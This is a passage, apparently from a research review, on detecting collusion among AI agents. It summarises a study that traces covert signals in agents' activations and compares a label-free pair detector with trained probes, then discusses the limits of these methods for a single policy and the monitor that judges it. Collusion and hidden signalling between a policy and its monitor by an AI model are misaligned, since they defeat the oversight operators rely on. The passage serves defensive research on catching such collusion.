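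In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) describe another method, which needs no labelled examples of collusion. It translates each agent's activations into a list of words the model is likely to output, then looks for pairs of agents that share concepts with each other but not with the rest of the group. On NARCBench's main scenarios, it reached an average AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.993 for trained probes. On scenarios where agents had different roles, its AUROC fell to 0.519, close to chance, while the trained probes reached 0.729.

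Molinari and Bettineschi also found traces of covert messages in the model that receives them. In a card game where one agent secretly signals the count to another, they swapped two concepts in the receiver's activations. The share of negative counts that the receiver read as high rose from 2% to 57%, while swapping random concepts had no effect. This suggests an operator might be able to find a mark's meaning inside a monitor even if it can't find the mark in the work. But the colluders in both experiments had instructions to collude, so the criticism by Mohsin and Rahman may apply to the detector's scores.

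None of these studies tests a single monitor judging a single policy. They use groups that discuss, vote or play a game, and most of their agents collude because someone told them to. The pair detector needs other agents for comparison and assumes that honest agents have the same role. But a policy and its monitor have different roles, and there may be no third agent to compare them with.

Probes also need access to a model's activations, which companies that sell models through an online service usually don't give customers. An operator that builds its own policy and rents an unrelated monitor may therefore be able to probe only the policy. That could still help, because in both kinds of collusion the policy has to decide to attack.
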